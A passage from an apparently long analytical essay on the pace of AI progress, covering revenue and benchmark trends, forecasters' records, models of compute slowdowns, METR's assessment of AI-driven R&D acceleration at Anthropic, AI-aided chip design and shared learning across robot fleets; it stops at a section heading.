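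Revenue is a more direct measure of practical value, and Todd prefers it to benchmarks because it is hard to game. The revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. The cost of training frontier models has grown about 3.5 times a year, so revenue has at least kept pace. This is good evidence that financial returns have not diminished, but weaker evidence about capability, because companies can also earn more by finding new customers for their models' existing capabilities. Growth sped up in early 2026 partly because Anthropic, whose revenue was growing about tenfold a year, made up a larger share of the total.

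### Gains where a computer can check the answer

Reinforcement learning suits mathematics and programming better than tasks such as choosing a research topic. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, reported large gains during 2025 on problems with checkable answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from over 100 fields, the best score rose from about 5 to 25 percent. The three measures on which Epoch found acceleration also consist mostly of programming and mathematics. If the speedup is limited to these subjects, general capability may still be growing at roughly the old rate.

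Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks also differ from real work in other ways. They involve no other people, seldom limit resources and rarely carry a penalty for mistakes. METR had listed these differences itself. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that succeeding half the time is a low bar. That matters when deciding whether to rely on a model, but it hardly affects the growth rate, because METR finds very similar trends at an 80 percent success rate.

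METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends on benchmarks in other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, although time horizons differed widely between areas. The data were less reliable, however, and these tasks, too, have results that someone can score.

In its November update, METR tried tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results show that models are weaker at judgment, but not whether their judgment is improving more slowly. Determining that would require several years of scores on the same tasks.

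The best evidence from real work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the company's agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

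Naam calculates from these data that OpenAI's agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about 9 minutes. The horizons predicted from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam concludes that METR's chart badly misrepresents both what AI can do and how fast it improves.

Naam's claim about the level is better supported than the claim about growth. In October, agents did better on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could handle at that success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. OpenAI's staff may have changed which tasks they delegated as the agents improved, which could bias the comparison either way. Growth could also be slower at the 80 percent success rate Naam uses. Part of the difference in level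 comes from how task length is measured. METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast, so a "three-hour task" inside OpenAI may be far harder than one of METR's.

### How past forecasts fared

Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 were fairly accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the actual result was 40.7 percent. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6 percent. The largest error was on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where forecasters guessed 20 percentage points too low.

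Forecasts for 2026 were less accurate. In January, a METR researcher's median forecast for the year was a 24-hour time horizon, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By March, the same researcher had written *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, because Claude Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Lee calculated in April that week-long tasks would arrive in 2027 at the old pace of doubling every six or seven months, but METR's update puts them in 2026.

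In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted a score of 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and the best models reached 94 percent by September.

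Scores on FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, rose even faster. The best score was about 5 percent when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

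Such a leap is less sudden than it looks, because percentage scores follow the S-shaped curve behind the ECI. Suppose a model's capability rises by one unit every two and a half months, with *a* equal to 1 as before. Its score would rise from 5 to 27 percent in five months and from 27 to 73 percent in the next five, then slow down. A forecaster who extended the first five months in a straight line would guess far too low, even though capability grew at a constant rate. The misses on FrontierMath therefore show that progress was fast, but not that it was speeding up.

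Forecasters have also overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI that could by now do tasks lasting months. Naam estimates that it overstated the length of real research tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100.

### If compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker have modeled how slower growth in compute, whether from financial limits or power shortages, would delay future time horizons. *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity* (Becker, 2025) explains that the model assumes the logarithm of the time horizon grows in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Under this assumption, if compute's growth rate halves around 2028, the time horizon's growth rate also halves. "Compute" here could mean the compute for training, for experiments or for research as a whole.

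The delay depends on how far away a milestone is when the slowdown starts. If growth falls to a fraction *s* of its old rate, a milestone that was *t* months away will take *t*/*s* months, a delay of *t*(1/*s* − 1) months. With *s* = 1/2, the remaining wait doubles. The table applies this to tasks that take a person a year of work, or about 2,000 hours, starting from a horizon of 40 hours at the end of November 2026.

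| Doubling time of the horizon | Year-long tasks without a slowdown | If growth halves in January 2028 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | March 2030 | June 2032 | 26 months |
| 3.6 months | August 2028 | March 2029 | 7 months |

Halving the logarithmic growth rate is a somewhat harsh assumption. If compute growth fell from 5 times a year to between 2.5 and 3 times, the logarithmic rate would be 57 to 68 percent of the old one, and the 26-month delay would shrink to between 12 and 20 months.

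The 26-month delay depends more on the assumption that all sources of progress slow along with compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* attributes about 46 percent of recent progress to training compute. If better algorithms and data kept supplying the rest at the same rate, halving compute growth would slow progress by only 23 percent, and the delay would be about 8 months. The full 26 months is plausible if researchers need more compute for experiments to keep finding better algorithms.

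Recent data do not fit well with a fixed link between growth in compute and growth in capabilities. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, yet the ECI began rising more than twice as fast with reasoning models. Anthropic's internal version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Becker allows that an advance on the scale of the transformer could make the trend line steeper, and considers the proportional link reasonable only as long as AI cannot speed up its own progress without more hardware.

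## Whether AI now speeds up its own development

Becker's assumption about compute no longer holds if AI starts to do the research itself. Laboratories already use their models to write code, run experiments and analyze the results. If better models get more research done, algorithmic efficiency rises sooner. A laboratory can then train an even better model on the same chips, or run more copies of the one it has. Those models then do more research. Unlike the feedback through revenue, this loop can continue without additional chips. Recursive self-improvement is its extreme form, in which AI improves itself without human help.

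### When the loop accelerates

Let *E* be cumulative research effort, meaning all the research anyone has done so far, and *A* algorithmic efficiency, with both starting at 1. The *returns to research effort*, *r*, is the number of times *A* doubles when *E* doubles, so *A* = *Eʳ*. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the effort added each year is proportional to *A*:

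d*E*/d*t* = *kEʳ*.

This is Kurzweil's loop again, with *r* as the exponent. Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the one before, but 2ʳ times as many researchers do it. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2ʳ = 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the last. The table uses an assumed length of one year for the first doubling.

| | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling of effort | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
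| Second | 17 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 34 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| Fifth | 48 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Total time | 11.2 years | 5 years | 2.8 years |
| Gain in algorithmic efficiency | 5.7× | 32× | 181× |

With *r* = 1.5, efficiency would double infinitely many times within 41 months. In practice, *r* would fall as algorithms approached whatever limits they have.

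With *r* = 0.5 the boost from AI fades. Suppose a tool permanently doubles what every researcher gets done but never improves. Efficiency at first rises twice as fast. But as cumulative effort grows, each year's work becomes a smaller fraction of the total, and growth gradually returns to its old rate. The laboratory stays 2ʳ times ahead of where it would have been, but its lead no longer grows. Growth stays faster only if the tool keeps improving, and in this model it improves fast enough only if *r* is at least 1.

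### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* from history by dividing the doublings of efficiency by the doublings of cumulative effort over the same period, but neither number is well known. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress multiplies efficiency by 1.5 to 64 each year (90 percent interval). If cumulative effort had doubled every year, that range would put *r* anywhere from 0.6 to 6.

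Published estimates also fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's *Do the returns to software R&D point towards a singularity?* (2024) estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) used a central value of 1.2 for AI research, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

Effort is hard to measure because a count of researchers or papers ignores how good they are. Worse, researchers' computing power grew along with their numbers, so an estimate that credits all progress to people makes *r* too high for a loop in which only the number of researchers grows. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, has suggested that the speed of research grows roughly as

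(researchers' speed)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45.

By that formula, an *r* of 1.4 estimated without accounting for compute would fall to 1.4 × 0.55 ≈ 0.8 with the stock of chips fixed, and the loop would fade instead of accelerating. But more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that many experiments need, which would raise *r* part of the way back. Because the evidence is so uncertain, looking for acceleration directly makes more sense.

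### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has examined this question most closely so far. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and described the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

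According to the extracts in TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, code output and spending on AI agents. It also arranged about 15 interviews, which excluded the most sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld a few other items, and METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

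METR's main measurement used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking its other evidence into account, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

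Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. According to METR, either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

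Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, The Indian Express reports. An earlier estimate of 1.7 times, which Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model, did not include the newest models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). With them included, a lasting change in the trend looks more plausible than a single jump. But Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would exaggerate any later acceleration.

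The cause of faster progress can't be identified from a steeper trend line alone. Epoch AI's own index had already begun rising faster in 2024, around the time laboratories started training models to reason, so a better training method may be enough to cause an acceleration.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it as of October 2026, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If that guess is right and progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Progress without AI's help would be 1.18 times as fast as before, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9 / 1.18).

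The public cannot check the 80 percent figure. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. Brinsa describes one researcher who said people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason.

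Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other laboratories how to go faster. Both claims may well be true, but readers must still rely on METR's judgment because they can't check the redacted data themselves. METR acknowledged that this was far from ideal.

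Anthropic's earlier public statements may have understated the speedup from AI. Brinsa recounts that the company's public risk report in August put it at less than double. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR does not have Anthropic's stake in the result, and its staff had not expected to find much acceleration, so it would be a mistake to treat their conclusion as company publicity. But the 80 percent figure is still a guess, based on evidence with several plausible interpretations.

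### From lines of code to research

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of AI's help in informal polls in October 2026, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and for counting a missing answer as a "no".

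People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on tasks that 16 experienced programmers had chosen from their own projects. They took 19 percent longer with AI, yet afterward believed it had made them 20 percent faster, as IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* recounts. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Their mistaken belief is a better reason than the slowdown to distrust the answer of 12. METR has since found it hard to repeat the experiment because programmers no longer want to work without AI.

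Measuring output avoids relying on people's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per person each day as they had from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR analyzed what the increase might mean for research, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the analysis.

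Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model (the Cobb-Douglas function), research output is then proportional to

(code)^0.5 × (everything else)^0.5.

With eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else, output rises by √8 ≈ 2.8 times.

How much AI raises researchers' total output hardly depends on whether extra code can substitute for thinking and planning. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved some of their coding time to other work. To still produce eight times as much code, they would need AI to have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive, and the time saved would raise their total output by a factor of 2.75. If code is a good substitute, they will have spent more hours coding, so AI need only have made each hour about five times as productive, and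 total output would rise by a factor of 2.9.

Code quality affects the estimate more. AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also writes longer code. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the uncertainty was large. Correcting for this too lowers the estimate to about 2. Kwa considers 2.5 a reasonable central figure, and notes that it would be higher if AI also helps with work other than coding.

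### Why doubling progress takes much more than doubling productivity

When researchers become more productive, AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because part of the progress comes from training compute rather than their work, and because their experiments take compute as well as time. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses these two facts to work backward from METR's result. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study behind that result.

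If training compute normally grows 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 6-fold, as in earlier estimates, compute supplies 2.3 doublings of effective compute a year and algorithms 2.6, for a total of 4.9. Algorithms would have to supply 7.0 doublings, 2.7 times as many as before, to raise the total 1.9 times, to 9.3, without faster growth in compute. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, so the speed of algorithmic research is proportional to the square root of researchers' productivity. Researchers would therefore have to be 2.7² ≈ 7.3 times as productive.

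The same steps work in the other direction. For the late-2025 row of this table, Kwa's formula turns a 2.5-fold rise in code per person into a 1.6-fold rise in productivity.

| Basis | Researchers' productivity | Speed of algorithmic progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code output, late 2025 | 1.6× | 1.3× | 1.1× |
| Kwa's central estimate, spring 2026 | 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.3× |
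| Required if AI alone explains METR's result | 7.3× | 2.7× | 1.9× |
| Staff's own estimates, October 2026 | 12× | 3.5× | 2.3× |

The code written in late 2025 could explain only a small acceleration, which fits METR's view that other causes mattered a good deal then. By the following spring, AI could explain an acceleration of about 1.3 times, the bottom of the range METR considers plausible. For AI to have caused even 80 percent of the extra progress, it would have to make researchers about 5.6 times as productive, more than twice Kwa's estimate.

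Some of that gap may be real improvement, since Anthropic's staff had better models by October. AI may also help with planning and analysis, which Kwa leaves out. Alternatively, the AECI may overstate the acceleration because it consists mostly of tasks with checkable answers. Cotra's own estimate of the productivity required is higher still, at around 10 times, because researchers who work faster use up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra notes that this is close to the staff's answer of 12, but agreement between a rough calculation and an informal poll is weak evidence.

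A claim of tenfold productivity is also stronger than it sounds. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares a fourfold gain to every employee working without AI but fitting four hours of work into each hour, on everything from meetings to coding. The piece calls it very unlikely that AI was helping Anthropic that much when the company reported a fourfold gain earlier in 2026.

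### How much AI does on its own

The simple growth model assumes that AI does all the research, but at Anthropic people still direct the research. Staff told METR that the speedup came mainly from AI assistance, though there were signs that AI working alone would soon matter more. In April 2026 the company said, in a passage Kwa quotes, that the gains from its Claude Mythos Preview model were mostly in engineering, not research judgment. According to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, METR concluded that AI alone cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model.

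A coding assistant can save a researcher two days of programming even if it has no good research ideas. But until AI can also choose and judge the experiments, running more copies of an AI system will not have the same effect as adding researchers, and the feedback loop will be slower than the simple model implies.

### Experiments still take time and chips

Suppose an idea takes two days to program and five days to test. If AI makes programming ten times as fast, the total falls from seven days to 5.2, so the researcher gets through ideas only 1.35 times as fast. Even instant programming would raise this only to 1.4. Researchers can test several ideas at once if they have spare chips, but a laboratory's chips are usually busy.

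How tight this limit is depends on whether more thought can replace experiments. Greenblatt assumes it can, up to a point. In his formula, making researchers 10 times as fast on the same chips makes research 10^0.55 ≈ 3.5 times as fast, and making them 100 times as fast makes it 12.6 times as fast. But if every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, research stops speeding up once the chips are fully used. It is hard to tell from past data which case is right, because no laboratory has had a hundredfold increase in researchers without more chips.

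For now, AI laboratories are also getting more chips. Kwa assumes that their compute triples each year, which by Greenblatt's formula makes research 3^0.45 ≈ 1.6 times as fast even if nobody works faster. A laboratory can therefore keep accelerating for a while even if *r* is too low to sustain the loop without more chips. If compute growth slows, as seems likely after 2027, research will slow too.

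### Turning better algorithms into better models

A new algorithm improves a laboratory's models only once the laboratory trains one with it. If efficiency doubled every month and a training run took three months, the finished model would rely on methods only an eighth as efficient as the latest, so the laboratory would do better with shorter runs. The earlier formula gives a best run length of 8.6 months at recent rates of progress, but about six weeks if efficiency doubles every month.

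A run one-sixth as long uses one-sixth of the training compute. The laboratory takes this loss only once, and at that pace it would recover the loss in under three months. Training time can therefore delay the loop without stopping it. The loss would be greater if the best new methods were scale-dependent.

Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training within about four months of one another, which suggests that a new generation does not necessarily require a year-long training run. But the models may have shared an initial training run, with only the later stages repeated.

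### Many researchers or faster ones

The simple growth model also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. In human teams, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the output, because people duplicate one another's work and have to wait for results before deciding what to try next. Economists often represent this by making research output proportional to *N^λ*, where *N* is the number of researchers and *λ* is less than 1. If *λ* is 0.5, a hundred researchers achieve ten times as much as one.

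In the loop, this replaces *r* with *λr*. With a *λ* of 0.5, an *r* of 1.5 would become 0.75, so extra copies alone would give only a temporary boost that fades. Cotra similarly distinguishes between giving each researcher a team of ten and giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside. The calculation from METR's result requires the second, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched that speedup however many people it hired.

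AI agents doing research might lose less from dividing up work than human researchers do. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge, and a laboratory can use efficiency gains to make the model faster or more capable instead of running more copies. Nobody has measured *λ* for AI agents doing research, and its value could determine whether the loop accelerates.

METR looked for bottlenecks inside Anthropic in algorithms, data, and compute for training or experiments, and found no sign of any that would prevent further progress within 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, since its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. A bottleneck that only slows progress is also easier to miss than one that prevents it.

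Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's comparison of two periods can't establish whether it compounds, because a boost that later fades and a loop that keeps accelerating could both double the rate of progress at first. Over several more generations of models, only the loop would keep raising the pace without faster growth in compute. METR did see signs that some growth rates had risen further recently, but a few months of data aren't enough to tell the two apart.

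### AI that designs chips and speeds up their code

AI can also help design the chips it runs on, or write code that uses them better. In 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* that reinforcement learning could arrange the blocks of a chip in under six hours, about as well as human experts or better. Google has used the system, now called AlphaChip, on several generations of its TPUs. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) says that it placed 25 blocks of the Trillium chip with 6.2 percent less wiring than human experts.

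Other chip designers dispute how much of this is due to AI. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the method and found that simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, usually did better. Google's researchers replied that Cheng's team had skipped the system's training on earlier chips and given it far too little compute. Google's use of the layouts in real products is good evidence that they work, but outsiders cannot rerun the comparison on Google's private designs. Using 6.2 percent less wiring also does not make a chip 6.2 percent faster.

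Faster code reaches users sooner because it runs on chips that a company already owns. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to propose changes to a program and keeps the changes that pass automatic tests. The system sped up one important piece of Gemini's training code by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent. When training compute grows fivefold a year, that saving equals about two days of growth. The system also found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing power worldwide.

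These gains come from the early days of AI agents, and later models may find larger ones, up to the limit of full utilization. Chip designs have more room to improve. If AI doubled the logarithmic growth rate of price-performance, raising annual growth from 1.49 times to 2.2 times, training compute could grow 7.8 times a year instead of 5.2 on the same spending trend. But new chips have to be manufactured and installed in data centers before they can help train the next model, so this feedback loop would be much slower than the one through algorithms.

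## Whether robots that share what they learn improve faster

A better algorithm can run on every chip a laboratory owns as soon as someone copies the code. Pratt's "cloud robotics" would spread physical skills in a similar way through *shared learning*, in which robots train on one another's experience. How much this speeds up progress depends on how much one robot's experience helps another learn.

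### From one robot to a fleet

A robot records its camera images, joint sensor readings and motor commands many times a second. A company uses the recordings from all its robots to train one neural network to predict the right command in each situation, then copies the network to every robot. Most of the recordings come from teleoperation, in which people steer the robots by remote control, because a robot that cannot yet do a task has no successes to learn from.

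A hundred identical robots gather experience a hundred times as fast as one. If errors fall with the square root of the amount of data, robots that share this experience will make a tenth as many errors as a robot that has practiced alone for the same time. But that ratio stays fixed, and progress still slows down, because a fleet of constant size needs four times as much accumulated data each time it halves its errors.

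*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes a Google project that trained one network on data from many robot arms. Over two months, between 6 and 14 arms at a time made about 800,000 attempts to pick objects out of bins. The arms differed slightly in camera angle and gripper wear. In a second experiment, eight arms of another type made over 900,000 attempts, and combining data from both types made grasping more reliable.

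### Translating actions between bodies

Robots with different bodies cannot simply copy one another's motor commands, because turning the third joint by ten degrees does different things to different arms. The usual solution is to describe what the gripper does instead of what the joints do. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman et al., 2023) used seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. If a recorded action moves the gripper 2 cm forward and closes it, each arm's controller calculates the joint angles needed to do the same.

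This translation was rough. O'Neill and colleagues did not align the robots' coordinate systems, so the same command could move one arm forward and another sideways. The numbers stood for positions in some recordings and speeds in others. The network therefore had to infer from the camera image what its commands would do. Seven numbers also cannot describe the separate fingers of a humanoid's hand.

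There are other ways to handle differences between robots' bodies. *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) describes handheld grippers that people use to demonstrate a task without a robot. The grippers record each movement relative to their last position, and different robot arms can then carry it out. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), another survey, describes a system called Mirage that alters the camera image instead. It covers the new robot with a picture of the one the network was trained on, in the same pose.

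### Pooled data against a robot's own

O'Neill and colleagues combined 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. They trained networks on data from nine kinds of robot arm. In 3,600 trials, they compared these with networks trained on one robot's data. On five small datasets, the average success rate was 50 percent higher with pooled data. Results were mixed for robots that had plenty of their own data.

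In *When Does Legacy Data Start to Help?*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a smaller change to a robot's body. They gave a wheeled humanoid new cameras and a new gripper, and tested whether recordings from the old version still helped. They measured each success rate over 60 trials.

| Study and test | Own data only | With other robots' data |
|---|---|---|
| O'Neill: Google's robot, familiar tasks, small network | 92% | 73% |
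| O'Neill: WidowX arm at Stanford, familiar tasks, small network | 40% | 27% |
| O'Neill: Google's robot, new objects and places, large network | 62% | 61% |
| O'Neill: Google's robot, skills recorded only on other robots, large network | 27% | 76% |
| Wang: putting a flower in a vase, 4.3 hours of new data | 10% | 10% |
| Wang: same, 15.6 hours of better new data | 23% | 87% |
| Wang: inserting a pen, early data | 57% | 65% |
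| Wang: same, better data | 72% | 98% |
| Wang: same, more data | 85% | 93% |

Pooling made the small network worse because its 35 million parameters were too few to learn from so many robots' data. A network with 55 billion parameters scored 91 percent on the Google robot's familiar tasks, about the same as the small network trained only on that robot's data. The large gain came on skills that were in the WidowX arm's data but not in the Google robot's. When O'Neill and colleagues removed the main WidowX dataset, success on those skills fell from 76 to 43 percent, so about two-thirds of the gain came from data collected on one other kind of robot.

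Wang and colleagues conclude that old data do nothing until the new robot has some grasp of the task, then help a great deal, then help less as success approaches 100 percent. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a few tasks and one robot. The better flower recordings differed in quality as well as quantity, and the early pen result doesn't fit the pattern well, because a robot that succeeded 57 percent of the time should have gained much more than 8 points. If the conclusion holds, a company that upgrades its robots can keep much of the value of its old data, but only after collecting some new data. On another task, waiting until the new robot had some grasp of it before adding the old data cut collection time from 8 hours to 1.5.

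Google DeepMind also found that the benefit of shared data depends on how much data a robot already has. Its March 2025 model, Gemini Robotics, learned on one type of two-armed robot and then adapted to others with a little extra data. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that the adapted model did about as well as, or slightly better than, a network trained for each task when the tasks were familiar, and coped far better with unfamiliar objects and visual distractions. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) compares training on one robot's data with training on data from three. The humanoid, which had the least data of its own, gained most from the other two robots' data, while the robot with the most data gained little until DeepMind added a training method that aligns the movements of different bodies.

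*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the most striking transfer of a skill between robots so far, by a model from Physical Intelligence. The company had recorded people folding laundry mostly with small, light robots, and never with a particular pair of heavy industrial arms. The model still folded shirts with those arms in 80 percent of attempts, while ten expert operators trying it by remote control for the first time succeeded in 80.6 percent. The model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms, rather than just replaying the movements of people, who had usually tilted the smaller robots' grippers.

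This result shows that shared data can replace the first round of data collection on a new robot, but nobody trained a comparison model on folding data from the industrial arms, so it doesn't show whether shared data works better than the robot's own. The model typically succeeded 60 to 80 percent of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot, compared with over 90 percent on many familiar tasks. It is also hard to tell how new the tasks were. The model learned to load a sweet potato into an air fryer with step-by-step spoken guidance, but The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that its training data included a robot arm putting a bottle into an air fryer.

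### More data and more varied data

A fleet that repeats one job gathers a lot of data quickly, but most of it may be redundant. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured this with over 40,000 demonstrations, which people recorded with handheld grippers, and more than 15,000 trials on real robots. In one task, the robot had to put a computer mouse on its pad. After training on 50 demonstrations from each of 32 locations, with a different mouse in each, it succeeded about 90 percent of the time in new locations. Further demonstrations from the same locations hardly helped.

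Training in more places helped, roughly according to a power law. The robot scored 0.93 out of 1 after training in 32 places, and the fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191. That is 37 times as many places to cut the shortfall to about a seventh, so the shortfall shrinks approximately with the square root of the number of places. Data from a thousand robots would be far more useful if each worked in a different home than if they all worked in one warehouse.

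Ai and colleagues tested variety in another way, by removing data. Removing the fifth with the most varied tasks made the model clearly worse at new tasks, while removing a random fifth did much less harm. Adding poor-quality demonstrations of laundry folding could also make the model worse, but not if each recording was labeled with its speed, quality and mistakes, which let the model learn from clumsy attempts without imitating them.

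The largest dataset discussed here belongs to the company Generalist AI. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, reports 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects, growing by 10,000 hours a week. Prediction error on new tasks fell as a power law in the amount of data, although models with a billion parameters stopped improving early and only larger ones kept improving. The company's next model, GEN-1, was trained on over 500,000 hours. Generalist AI reports these success rates for GEN-1 with about an hour of robot data for each task:

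| Task | No earlier training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first step isolates the effect of the earlier training, which raised average success from 19 to 64 percent. The second step combines more data with more compute, better algorithms and practice on the task itself, so its gains can't be attributed to data alone. This also isn't strictly shared learning between robots, because the earlier training used no robot data, only recordings from devices that people wore while they worked.

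Other developers report similar curves. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on over 100,000 hours of data. In tests using up to 20,000 of those hours, its errors kept falling as data increased. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) found continued gains with about 20,000 hours of data from nine types of robot. A survey, *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026), cites a meta-analysis of 327 papers which found that robots improve faster than language models as data, model size and compute increase. It also cites a study in which broad earlier training cut the data needed for a new task by a factor of 3 to 5.

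Many of these curves measure errors in predicting recorded movements, and in the mouse study those errors were a poor guide to success on real robots. Generalist did find that success rose with the amount of data, but controlled studies are still rare, according to the survey.

### The 100,000-year gap

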